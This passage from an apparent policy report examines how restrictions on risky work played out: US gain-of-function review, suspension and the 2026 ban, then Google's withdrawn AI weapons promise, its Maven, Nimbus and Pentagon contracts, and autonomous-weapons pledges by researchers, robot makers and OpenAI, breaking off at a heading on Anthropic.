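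### Rare research or a narrow filter

There were only four referrals between the end of 2017 and 2024, possibly because few scientists do this kind of research. In 2012, Fauci counted only four or five groups making H5N1 more transmissible, and in 2016 the federal biosecurity board proposed special oversight for a small subset of gain-of-function work. The 2014 pause initially stopped 18 projects, but it used a broader definition, and NIH soon released several of them.

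The other explanation is that NIAID referred too few proposals. The institute had already selected these proposals for their scientific merit, and referring them meant delay and possibly refusal. Critics had grounds for suspicion because in 2016 the institute had accepted EcoHealth's own assurances that the pause did not cover its experiments in Wuhan.

The published numbers don't show why there were only four referrals. NIH officials told GAO that the agency supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the pathogens and toxins covered by separate rules on dual-use research, which is research that someone could misuse to cause harm. Four is very few by comparison, but the NIH figure includes any work with a listed pathogen, even if nobody meant to make the pathogen more dangerous. More useful figures would be how many proposals NIAID's committee screened, how many it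 cleared without a referral, and how many applicants removed experiments to avoid one.

Changes that applicants make before any referral matter most for judging the rule's effect. An applicant might drop a dangerous experiment because of the review, which is restraint, or describe the same experiment in milder terms, which is evasion. Neither leaves a trace in the record. Applicants had more reason to do one or the other after the panel turned down the influenza centers' proposal.

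GAO had criticized the referral step in 2023. According to its 2026 report, it recommended that the health department develop standard terms for identifying proposals that needed departmental review, because referrals could not be consistent without them. It also recommended telling the public more about who took part in the reviews and how they applied the criteria. GAO repeated an earlier recommendation that a single federal body assess the combined risk from all high-containment laboratories, including privately funded work on pathogens with pandemic potential. The department neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations on its review process, and none of the three had taken effect by December 2025. By contrast, federal departments had carried out all but nine of the 58 recommendations on pathogen research that GAO had made over the previous decade.

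In its 2026 report, GAO found that the department's agencies had procedures for judging the risks of pathogen research and that these were consistent with federal biosafety guidance. Its auditors mainly examined policies, forms and summary data and interviewed officials. They did not recheck individual referral decisions, so their favorable finding concerns the system's design more than its results. The agencies already reported the outcomes of some risk reviews to the White House but not to the public. Officials at ASPR and the CDC supported publishing totals, including the number of projects refused because of risk. GAO recommended that the department publish these totals, and the department again neither agreed nor disagreed.

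A narrow definition probably explains much of the low count, since few groups did the most disputed experiments. But the funder controlled referrals and published nothing about the cases it did not refer, so nobody outside the government can tell how much the funder's own interest reduced the count.

### The suspension of 2025

In May 2024 the government adopted a broader policy to replace both P3CO review and the dual-use rules, effective May 6, 2025. It required researchers and their institutions to decide initially whether a project was covered. COGR, an association of research universities, warned its members that they would have to identify work previously exempt from review.

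The 2024 policy barely took effect. On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a new policy. Two days later, NIH's *Implementation Update* withdrew the agency's instructions for carrying out the 2024 policy and announced that it would no longer accept new applications for such research.

The order's definition covered research on any infectious agent or toxin if the research could have "significant societal consequences" and sought or achieved at least one of seven outcomes. It no longer depended on whether a pathogen could cause a pandemic. Some of the outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, were familiar from the earlier disputes. Others included making it resistant to useful drugs, helping it evade detection, and weakening the immune response against it.

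NIH told grantees on June 18, in its *Implementation Update* (2025), that it would end support for covered work in "countries of concern" and in countries without adequate oversight, and suspend support for it everywhere else. It would accept no requests for exceptions, unlike in the 2014 pause. Grantees had until June 30 to search their projects for anything NIH had missed. The University of Michigan (2025) gave its faculty until June 25 to fill out a self-assessment or contact its biosafety staff.

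#### The shortened list

NIH also searched its own grants, which led to an open disagreement over which projects to include. According to an agency statement on X, reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the director's office asked NIAID to identify projects that could meet the order's definition. Institute staff drew up a list, then removed the projects they judged not to be dangerous gain-of-function research. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, told them to submit the full list for a temporary pause.

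The Treatment Action Group (2025), an advocacy organization that works on tuberculosis, HIV and hepatitis C, reported that more than 40 awards were suspended as a result, and counted at least 22 that concerned tuberculosis. It cited a *Washington Post* report that Memoli had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH's reviewers considered safe. It also cited a letter, obtained by *Science*, in which he flagged another 172 awards to the White House for possible suspension. The group is not a neutral source, because it campaigns for this research, but NIH's own statement confirms its central claim that a senior official overruled the staff's assessment.

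NIH had flagged twelve of the tuberculosis awards under the part of the definition covering drug resistance and evading detection. The Treatment Action Group objected that most of the suspended studies used common techniques to find the genes that let the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or escape the immune system. Patients already carry resistant strains, and the studies were meant to help defeat those strains. In some of the other studies, researchers were trying to weaken the bacterium. All had passed peer review and complied with the existing safety rules. The group also argued that tuberculosis, which kills more people than any other single infectious agent, endangers the public far more than the suspended studies do.

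NIH replied that the staff had "inappropriately made an assessment" that was not theirs to make, because the order left the final determination to a future policy. It did not argue that the tuberculosis studies were dangerous. NIH's argument has some merit. NIAID had funded these grants, so if its staff could choose which ones to exempt, the funder would again be deciding how far a restriction on its own program reached. A short pause for every doubtful case would have kept that decision open for someone more independent.

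Nobody can apply the order's definition without an expert assessment of the project. The definition covers a project only if it could have significant societal consequences, and judging whether a laboratory study of tuberculosis could have them requires knowledge of the disease. In the June notice, NIH had promised to suspend projects "meeting the definition", not every project that might meet it. The case for pausing projects first and assessing them later also depended on the assessment coming soon. The order gave officials 120 days to write the new policy, according to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*. That put the deadline in early September 2025, and officials finished the policy more than ten months late.

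The suspension stopped funding, which a voluntary pledge may or may not do. It is much less clear how much it reduced the danger, since about half of the stopped awards concerned a slow-spreading, treatable disease. Bromley and Powell describe this gap between means and ends, though here it arose from reading a rule broadly. P3CO review may have had the opposite problem of catching too little.

### The ban of July 2026

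The United States Government (2026) dated its new policy July 20 and released it on July 28. NIH's director welcomed it in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) as the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy's seven outcomes are nearly the same as the order's, but its ban also covers work with a "substantial risk" of producing one of them. The ban includes making mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules. Harm to public health, agriculture, the economy or the environment can count as a significant consequence.

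The P3CO panel could approve the creation of an enhanced pathogen if the benefits justified it, as it did for the two bird flu projects, but the new review body can't. It examines "potential" cases, where experts would see a non-trivial chance of a prohibited outcome, and a project may receive money only if the body finds that it falls outside the ban. The applicant's plan for reducing risk must therefore change the experiments enough to keep them outside the ban.

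The lead researcher first decides whether the work is covered and must confirm that decision in writing. If it might be covered, a committee at the researcher's institution helps weigh its risks and benefits. An official there certifies the application, and the funding agency checks it for anything the institution overlooked. If the agency wants to fund work that might be covered, the application goes to a single independent body for the whole government, which should normally give its recommendation within 90 days, or within 30 days for emergencies and national security.

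The policy also sets stricter rules for experiments that produce unexpected results, as EcoHealth's did. A researcher whose work may have crossed the policy's threshold must stop at once and notify the funder within 24 hours. Researchers and institutions that fail to recognize and report such a result can lose their current grants and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

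These rules correct some of the faults of P3CO review. The final reviewer no longer belongs to the department that pays for most of the research, and it must report its recommendations to the public every year, which partly addresses GAO's complaint about secrecy. But the reviewer examines in full only the cases that someone else has flagged. To find the rest, it may audit up to 25% of the statements in which researchers declare that their work is not covered, but does not have to audit any. Strong penalties for a false statement make concealment riskier, but they encourage cautious institutions to flag or abandon harmless work.

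#### Objections to the wording

Scientists disagreed about how much the policy would prohibit. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter controls, thought it could prove either too lax or too strict in practice, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. The policy's text supports his view, because a footnote to the definition calls for weighing a project's possible contribution to vaccines and treatments against its possible harm. Two reviewers who agree about what an experiment will do can therefore disagree about whether it is banned, because they value its benefits differently.

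GAO interviewed eight experts for its 2026 report. Four believed that gain-of-function research had helped to produce vaccines or treatments for specific viruses, and four did not. Seven agreed that it can pose safety and security risks.

Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosafety expert at Johns Hopkins University, told the same outlet that the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all research related to infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy's broad categories would hinder the response to future outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026). Brenna Doran, an infection-control consultant quoted in the same article, asked what specific gap another committee would fill. The history of P3CO review suggests that the gap is the lack of an independent check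 on which projects the funder refers. The new body will provide that check only if it uses its power to audit.

The ban applies to federal money. Institutions that receive it must also look for covered work funded by others and report it every year, but the policy states that stopping privately funded research would require a new law.

#### What was in place by the end of 2026

The policy gave agencies 90 days, until mid-October, to set up the review body and 120 days, until November 17, to issue guidance to research institutions. Another passage allows 180 days, until mid-January 2027, for implementation guidance. NIH had confirmed in its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that projects flagged in 2025 would stay paused until both the guidance and the review body were in place.

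Neither seems to have been ready on time. On November 24, a week after the deadline for guidance, the list of new rules in Harvard Medical School's *Immediate* still placed the policy under future changes to watch, with advice to keep monitoring the agencies. The list included an NIH notice on DNA synthesis from November 13, so its compilers were keeping up with the agency's announcements. As of early December, ASPR had posted no reviews under the new policy. It had said only that a federally funded research center would administer the review body and that details would follow "at a later date".

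The policy penalizes grantees who break its rules but not agencies that miss its deadlines. The end of the suspension therefore depends on officials who face no penalty for delay. The researchers' 2012 halt similarly came to depend on governments that had not settled their safety rules. NIH suspended the awards in mid-2025 pending an independent determination, which had still not been made by December 2026, about 17 months later.

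## Google's 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons

In June 2018 Google promised not to build AI for weapons. Like the scientists and funding agencies in the disputes over virus research, it had to decide what its restriction covered, in this case which of its own contracts, but no funder or regulator could overrule it. Google removed the promise's wording in February 2025 and agreed in April 2026 to let the Pentagon use its AI models for classified work.

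### Project Maven

In 2018 Google was a contractor on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone surveillance footage, partly to help the military find targets. The contract was worth only a few million dollars, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that thousands of employees signed a petition that April asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract, and that dozens resigned in May. Digital Trends put the number of signatures at more than 4,000.

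Google's leaders resisted at first, then let the contract expire. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over the work, and the Pentagon's program continued.

Pichai published Google's AI Principles on June 7, days after the company confirmed that it would leave Maven, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*. Google decided to leave under pressure from its employees. That decision is good evidence of what those employees could achieve in 2018, but it can't count as an effect of the pledge because it came first.

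### What the promise covered

Google's published principles set out seven aims, including safety and avoiding unfair bias, and then listed AI applications the company would not design or deploy. Google ruled out weapons and other technology "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", and technology whose purpose conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It also ruled out technology likely to cause overall harm, unless it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

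The words "principal purpose" narrowed the promise. It would clearly rule out a missile guidance system. But a cloud service or a language model has many purposes, so Google could sell one to an army and still claim to be keeping the promise, even if officers used it to plan attacks. It is uncertain whether the promise covered even Maven. Software that labels objects in drone video doesn't injure anyone by itself, but it might "directly facilitate" injury if officers use the labels to choose a target.

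Google also said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and would look for more such work. Kelleher pointed out that Google had not explained which weapons have injury as their principal purpose or whose norms counted as internationally accepted. CBS News noted that Pichai also didn't specify how anyone would hold the company to the principles. The promise had no deadline and no outside inspector. Google also stated a "willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time", which let it rewrite the list at any time.

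### How Google reviewed its projects

Within six months Google had set up a review process, which it described in December 2018. A responsible innovation team that included ethicists, social scientists, human rights specialists and lawyers made the first assessment. Senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, advised on technical questions, and a council of senior executives decided the hardest cases. Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020) adds that any employee could request a review and that the central team looked for risky work among planned research and customer deals. The executives could order major changes to a project or stop it.

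Google Cloud, the division that sells computing services to businesses and governments, had a separate committee for deals. According to Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021), its members were four senior executives who all had to agree on every decision, so one doubtful member could hold up a sale. But the committee covered only custom AI "beyond our generally available products". Sales of Google's standard tools apparently did not need its approval, whatever the customer planned to do with them. This gap mattered because the two most disputed contracts of the following years were largely for standard tools.

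All of these reviewers worked for Google. The company sometimes hired outside consultants, and in March 2019 it announced an external advisory council to consider difficult cases (Google, 2019). It dissolved the council in April after employees protested the choice of one member.

#### What the yearly reports disclosed

Google had completed more than 100 reviews under its AI principles by December 2018. It reported "hundreds" of reviewed projects in its *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) and again in 2020 and 2022. Most of the early cases fitted the principles, and most of those in the *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) could launch if the team followed the reviewers' suggestions. Google did not publish how many projects it refused, but it described several that it had stopped or changed.

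| Project | Decision | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose facial recognition service | Google held it back in 2018 and later offered vetted media companies a tool that recognizes only celebrities | Surveillance and other misuse |
| Text-to-speech models | Google published research but not the models | Imitating voices to deceive people |
| Credit scoring | Google Cloud turned down a product in 2019 and then many custom deals, and paused all such custom work | Unfair effects by gender and race |
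| Imagen, which makes images from text | Google had not released it to the public by late 2022 | Stereotypes and harmful images |

The credit-scoring case is the most persuasive because Google turned down specific deals that would have brought in money, which suggests that the reviewers had real power. But these accounts come from the company, which chose the examples, and none of them concerns a weapon or a military customer. They don't show how Google applied the weapons exclusion, or whether anyone had proposed a project that tested it. Guidance on the surveillance exclusion was still at the pilot stage in 2022, four years after the promise.

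The largest military contract that Google passed up in this period was JEDI, a Pentagon cloud program worth up to $10 billion. In October 2018 the company told reporters it would not bid, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit the AI Principles. It also lacked the government certifications for some of the work, so it might have stayed out anyway. The Pentagon later replaced JEDI with a $9 billion program that it split among several suppliers, and Google won a share in December 2022.

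### Project Nimbus

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply the Israeli government, including its military, with cloud computing and AI tools. The internal record of this decision is unusually full because journalists obtained documents that Google's staff wrote before and after the award.

The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) quotes a December 2020 email in which Edward du Boulay, a company lawyer, told executives that if Google won, it would have to accept a "non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government". He added that the government could change the terms on its own. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) describes a confidential risk assessment from January 2021. According to the assessment, Google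 would have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used the services and could not restrict what the defense ministry and security agency moved onto them. It also included a warning that customers might use the services in human rights violations, including in the West Bank, which would damage Google's reputation.

Google had hired Business for Social Responsibility, a human rights consultancy, to examine the deal. The consultants advised Google to withhold machine learning and AI from the Israeli military. But one estimate was that a dedicated data center for Israel could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, from private companies as well as the state. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, was to approve the bid personally, with full knowledge of the risks. Google won the contract three months later, and in 2022 The Intercept reported that Israeli state customers, including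 the defense ministry, had access to the full range of Google Cloud's AI tools. Google therefore seems not to have followed the consultants' main recommendation.

The risk assessment had also recommended that Google seek extra assurances from Israel, but it is not known whether Google received any. After Google won the contract, staff noted in a second report that Israel could extend it for up to 23 years, "with limited ability for Google to walk away". Leaked contract terms summarized by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre bar both suppliers from suspending access or restricting how Israeli agencies and military units use the services.

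Google says publicly that Nimbus falls under its normal terms of service and is not aimed at sensitive, classified or military work "relevant to weapons or intelligence services". Kent Walker, the president of global affairs, gave much the same answer in October 2024 when employees asked how the company kept Nimbus consistent with the AI Principles. But according to an overview on the Israeli government's procurement site, only an "adjusted" version of the terms applies. Israel keeps that version confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much it differs. Google did expect unclassified work from the defense ministry and from Shin Bet, the domestic security agency, according to one of the company's internal reports.

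These documents are strong evidence because employees wrote them for colleagues at the time and recorded facts awkward for the company. But The Intercept, which is openly critical of the contract, chose the passages. Google declined to answer The Intercept's detailed questions and sent a statement it had used before.

Nimbus probably did not break the weapons exclusion as Google had worded it, since general cloud computing is not a weapon. The exclusions on surveillance and human rights were harder to honor, because Google could apply them only if it knew what its customer was doing. It agreed to terms that left it little means of finding out and took away much of its ability to stop the service. NIH secured more information and control when it approved EcoHealth's virus experiments, by requiring EcoHealth to stop and report a dangerous result.

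### The removal of the promise in 2025

Google's review team lost its separate position in stages. In 2022 the company moved the team into its general compliance office and presented this as a sign that the process had matured. Early in 2024 *Wired* reported that Google was splitting up the team and moving most of its members to its trust and safety division. Such a move can weaken ethical review, because specialists who answer to a busier department have less time and standing to resist a deal, but it doesn't prove that the reviews became more lenient.

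On February 4, 2025, Google published revised principles without the promises on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, who heads the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the revision in a blog post. Google DeepMind had itself signed a 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons. The post described "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead it. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported that the post also called for companies and governments that share democratic values to work together on AI that protects people and "supports national security". When a reporter asked about the missing promises, a spokesperson pointed to the post, which did not mention them.

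Google dropped the weapons exclusion two weeks after Donald Trump's inauguration, which Pichai attended, but the timing does not establish a motive. The reasons Hassabis and Manyika gave would justify more defense work, but they don't explain why Google had to drop the exclusion to do it, since it had done defense work for years with the exclusion in place. Google could now accept contracts for technology whose main purpose was to injure people, and employees could no longer cite the promise to their managers.

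That spring, Alphabet's board opposed a shareholder proposal for an independent audit of whether customers' military and surveillance uses of its technology contributed to human rights harms. The board cited the AI Principles as one reason no further oversight was needed.

### The 2026 Pentagon agreement

By early 2026 Google was already a large supplier to the US military. The Pentagon had launched an AI service based on Gemini, Google's family of AI models, in December 2025. In March 2026 Google supplied Gemini agents for the department's three million staff to use on unclassified systems. The next step was to supply AI for classified networks, which the military uses for mission planning, intelligence analysis and weapons targeting.

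On April 27 hundreds of employees asked Pichai to refuse classified military work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). They argued that Google's staff could not find out what the military did with the models on classified networks. According to The Decoder, they wrote that the only way to avoid being associated with harmful uses was "to reject any classified workloads". Google signed the agreement at 4 p.m. the same day, according to a person quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

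The contract is not public, so its terms are known only from news reports, chiefly one in *The Information*. The Pentagon may use the models for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement says the models are "not intended for", and should not be used for, domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google has no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*.

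Lawyers and researchers who commented on these terms did not think the stated limits would bind the Pentagon. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the legal research group LawAI, said that OpenAI's earlier Pentagon contract seemed to guarantee against some kinds of mass surveillance and that Google's did not. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract. In July, after the Pentagon had announced classified agreements with eight companies, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the leaders of seven of them, including Google, that nobody could assess the safeguards without the full contracts (Warren, 2026). She asked for copies and for an account of what each company's cleared staff could see.

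Google called its classified deal with the Pentagon an extension of an agreement from the previous November. It told Reuters that giving the Pentagon access to its commercial models on industry-standard terms was "a responsible approach to supporting national security", according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. It also repeated its view that AI should not be used for mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. In 2018, Google had promised not to build AI for weapons even with human oversight.

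#### The drone-swarm contest

The day after the signing, news emerged that Google had withdrawn from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones. Google told the government of its decision on February 11, although its proposal had been among those selected. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cited records seen by reporters showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing", and a spokesperson said that it wanted to concentrate on projects where its models were most effective, according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*.

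If the review was the real reason, this is the clearest known case of Google refusing to build something close to a weapon. Yet it happened a year after the company deleted its promise. Someone at Google had also been willing to submit the proposal a few weeks earlier, which would have been stranger while the promise was in force.

### Staff influence in 2018 and 2026

Employees used the same methods against both contracts, with very different results.

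| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified agreement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | More than 4,000 | About 580 at first and about 1,000 a week later |
| Resignations | Dozens within a month of the petition | Several reported between June and October |
| Other suppliers | Palantir took over after Google left | OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms |
| Google's response | Did not renew the contract | Signed, and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military |

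Fewer people signed in 2026, but they included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, by The Next Web's count. About a third of the first signers withheld their names for fear of retaliation. In June, the technology journalist Collins reported in *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (2026) that a Google director had resigned over the Pentagon contracts. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, resigned in October over the company's military work for the United States and Israel, according to Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026). The BBC spoke to several other DeepMind employees who had left or were leaving, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

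Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven, blamed layoffs for the employees' weaker position. She also said that after 2018 the company had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organize. A DeepMind researcher who spoke anonymously to the same reporter said that many colleagues had not heard of the deal because management never clearly announced it. Both are critics of the company, but their explanations are consistent with the smaller number of signatures.

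Refusing had also become riskier since 2018, when Google gave up a small contract. In 2026 the Pentagon ordered its contractors to stop using models from Anthropic, a rival AI developer, and labeled the company a "supply chain risk" because it would not accept similar terms. Google's managers could point to that example and to the competitors that had already signed.

Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, tried to negotiate instead of organizing a protest. He drafted limits and oversight rules for government AI contracts. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner writes that senior managers insisted Google would not give in to the Pentagon, and that the company never evaluated his proposal. After the signing, he writes, Hassabis maintained that the AI Principles "haven't changed". Turner left after losing this argument and is not a neutral witness, but his account suggests that by 2026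 employees who objected had no promise to invoke and could point only to executives' personal assurances.

### Whether the promise changed practice

The argument that the promise restrained Google rests partly on caution that outsiders can't measure. Nolan's article describes Google as wary of defense projects for some time after Maven. Google set up a review process through which it turned down business, and it cited the principles when it stayed out of JEDI. The leaks about Nimbus concern cloud services and do not show that Google built a weapon.

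Skeptics can reply that the promise excluded only work Google did not want at the time. Its business was selling general-purpose services, which the promise still allowed it to sell to armed forces. It removed the wording once defense work had become more attractive. The drone-swarm withdrawal gives this view some support, because Google turned down weapons work even without a promise. But the reviewers of that proposal were continuing a practice that began with the 2018 principles, so the promise may have caused the company's reluctance.

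JEDI and Nimbus are the best test of how Google applied its principles. Both were contracts for general cloud computing, and neither clearly fell under the weapons exclusion. In 2018 Google gave uncertainty about how the Pentagon would use its services as one reason for not bidding on JEDI. By early 2021 its own staff had warned in more detail of the same uncertainty about Israel, but Google still bid on Nimbus. The principles had not changed, but Google read them more narrowly for Nimbus, when a large contract was available and pressure had eased from the thousands of employees who had forced it out of Maven shortly before the JEDI decision.

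The promise therefore seems to have changed practice in part for two or three years, though even JEDI is an uncertain example because Google also lacked required certifications. From Nimbus onward, the promise largely stopped restricting Google's work, at least for general-purpose services, and Google withdrew it in 2025. Since no regulator or customer could enforce the promise, the main consequence of breaking it was employees' anger, which Google could accept by 2026.

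## Pledges against autonomous weapons by robot makers, a university and AI companies

Google wrote its 2018 weapons promise for its own business. Other organizations made narrower promises in the same period, mostly about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. Campaigners collected signatures for a common text, a university president made a pledge to foreign colleagues, and robot makers and AI companies set limits for their customers. Few of these organizations had weapons work to give up, so most of the promises faced no real test. Anthropic faced one in 2026, when it refused to drop two limits on military use of its models and the Pentagon removed the models from its systems.

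### The 2018 pledge

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, released its *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* in Stockholm on July 18, 2018. More than 160 organizations from 36 countries had signed, along with 2,400 individuals (Future of Life Institute, 2018). In the pledge, they promised not to take part in developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons, and not to support others who did.

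The pledge covers many activities but only one kind of weapon. A company that sold parts to the maker of an autonomous weapon would arguably "support" its manufacture. But the signers described these weapons as "selecting and engaging targets without human intervention", so the pledge doesn't cover software that proposes targets as long as a person approves each attack. Signers decide for themselves whether their work violates the pledge. It has no end date, exit clause, reporting duty or inspector, and a signer who broke it would risk only embarrassment.

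Most signers had no autonomous weapons work to stop, so the fact that they have never built such a weapon is no evidence that the pledge works. The signers include national computing societies, university institutes, investment funds and the Sisters of St. Francis. Google DeepMind signed, but Google itself and the major arms manufacturers did not. The few signers with military business are better evidence of the pledge's effect.

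Google DeepMind develops the Gemini models that Google agreed to supply for classified military work. That contract's standard for autonomous weapons, "appropriate human oversight", is looser than the pledge's because a commander can oversee a weapon without choosing its targets. Elon Musk signed the pledge as an individual. His company xAI accepted similar Pentagon terms, and by September 2026 military staff were using its model Grok on Maven Smart System, the data and targeting platform that Palantir runs for the Pentagon, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

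Neither case proves a breach. A model's role in an autonomous weapon depends on how officers use it on closed networks, and the pledge gives nobody the right to ask about that use. Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian signer, also supplied armed forces, but it had made its own promise about autonomous weapons four years before the pledge, so signing added no new commitment.

No signer is known to have canceled a project because of the pledge. One could have done so quietly, since nobody collects reports on this, but the available evidence suggests that the pledge did not change the signers' work.

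### The boycott of KAIST

Three months before the pledge, a group of AI researchers got a promise from one university by threatening to boycott it. In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean science university, opened a center for military AI research with Hanwha Systems, part of a large arms group. In early April more than 50 researchers from about 30 countries said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or work with them until its president promised that the center would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales organized the boycott and later signed the institute's pledge.

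KAIST's president, Shin Sung-chul, gave the assurance at once, and the researchers called off the boycott within days. Shin also said that KAIST had never intended to build such weapons, in which case it had no project to stop. The center's announced plans included decision aids for commanders, navigation for large unmanned submarines, and software that recognizes and tracks objects. All of this work could continue under the assurance, although autonomous weapons also need object-tracking software.

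Outsiders could punish KAIST for breaking its promise by boycotting it, a penalty that the 2018 pledge lacked. But they would first have had to learn of a breach, and KAIST's assurance did not provide for inspections or reports. It is not clear that KAIST ever made President Shin's assurance a lasting internal rule, and he left office in 2021.

### Robot makers and their customers

Clearpath made small unmanned vehicles for customers that included armed forces. In August 2014 it promised not to build armed robots that take humans out of the decision to attack. It acknowledged that it had more to lose than most companies, and said it would keep supplying militaries with robots for tasks such as logistics and reconnaissance. The promise ruled out a plausible line of business, but Clearpath did not identify an order it had refused, so outsiders can't tell whether it lost any sales.

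By 2022 robot makers were more worried about what buyers did with their machines. The Robot Report noted that videos had circulated of commercial robots converted into weapons, some made by companies that would soon sign an open letter against the practice. Robert Playter, the chief executive of Boston Dynamics, complained of "makeshift efforts by individuals attempting to weaponize commercially available robots". On October 6 his company published the letter with Clearpath, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese company Unitree. According to Fortune (2022), they wrote, "We will not weaponize our advanced-mobility general-purpose robots", and promised not to support others in doing so.

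The companies could keep the first half of this promise by themselves, but the second half depended on their customers, and there they committed to less. They would try to make sure that buyers did not arm the robots (Liarokapis, 2022, *Not Weaponizing Robots*) by reviewing customers' plans "when possible" and exploring technical features that might reduce the risk. They set no date for either. The companies added that they did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and enforce their laws.

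The letter required little change at Boston Dynamics, whose sales terms already forbade buyers from using its four-legged robot Spot as a weapon. In early 2021, more than a year before the letter, the company had publicly objected when an art collective mounted a paintball gun on a Spot. A ban in a sales contract is more useful than an open letter because the seller can enforce it, for example by refusing further service to a buyer who breaks it. The ban is of little help once the buyer has resold the robot.

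Unitree's robot dogs are cheap, and dealers sell them around the world. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed soldiers at an exercise in Cambodia with a robot dog carrying a rifle, which observers identified as a Unitree model. Unitree denied selling to the Chinese military. Outsiders can't verify the denial, but it may be true even if the observers were right, because the army could have bought the robot from a dealer. Such footage is also easy to attribute to the wrong company. A note added in December 2022 to Michigan Tech's *Leading robotics firms say general purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022) mentioned a Chinese robot dog that carried a machine gun and could be dropped from a drone, but did not identify the maker.

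Even if the Cambodian identification is correct, Unitree may not have broken its promise, which was only not to arm the robots or help others do so. To make the promise effective, Unitree would have needed to find out whom its dealers sold to, which the letter did not clearly require.

Ghost Robotics, an American rival that did not sign the letter, had displayed a robot dog with a rifle at an army trade show in October 2021. The letter therefore had some weight, because the signers were promising to stay out of a market that already existed. But there is no sign that any of them had planned to enter it, so the letter probably changed little about what they built.

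### OpenAI's military ban

AI companies set limits for their customers through usage policies in their terms of service. Until January 2024, OpenAI's policy listed "military and warfare" among the prohibited uses. That month the company rewrote the policy and dropped the phrase, as The Intercept reported, but still forbade customers to develop or use weapons with its models. OpenAI said that some national security work fit its mission, and cited cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

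Even the earlier ban had not covered every way the military could get OpenAI's models, since Microsoft sells them under its own terms. The Intercept later reported that in October 2023, while the ban was in force, Microsoft had suggested in a presentation to the Pentagon that it could use OpenAI's image generator to help train battle-management software. OpenAI said it was not involved in the presentation.

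OpenAI's defense business grew quickly after the ban ended. In December 2024, it announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons maker, on defenses against drones. In June 2025, the Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. In late February 2026, within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified work. By September 2026, Vincent reported, staff were using ChatGPT on Maven.

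OpenAI withdrew its general ban on military use as the armed forces grew more interested in language models, and before it signed the contracts that the ban would have excluded. The ban had probably lost the company little business, because that interest was only beginning while the ban was in force. OpenAI kept its ban on weapons, but like Google's weapons exclusion, it did not rule out software that helps officers plan an attack.

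### Anthropic's two limits

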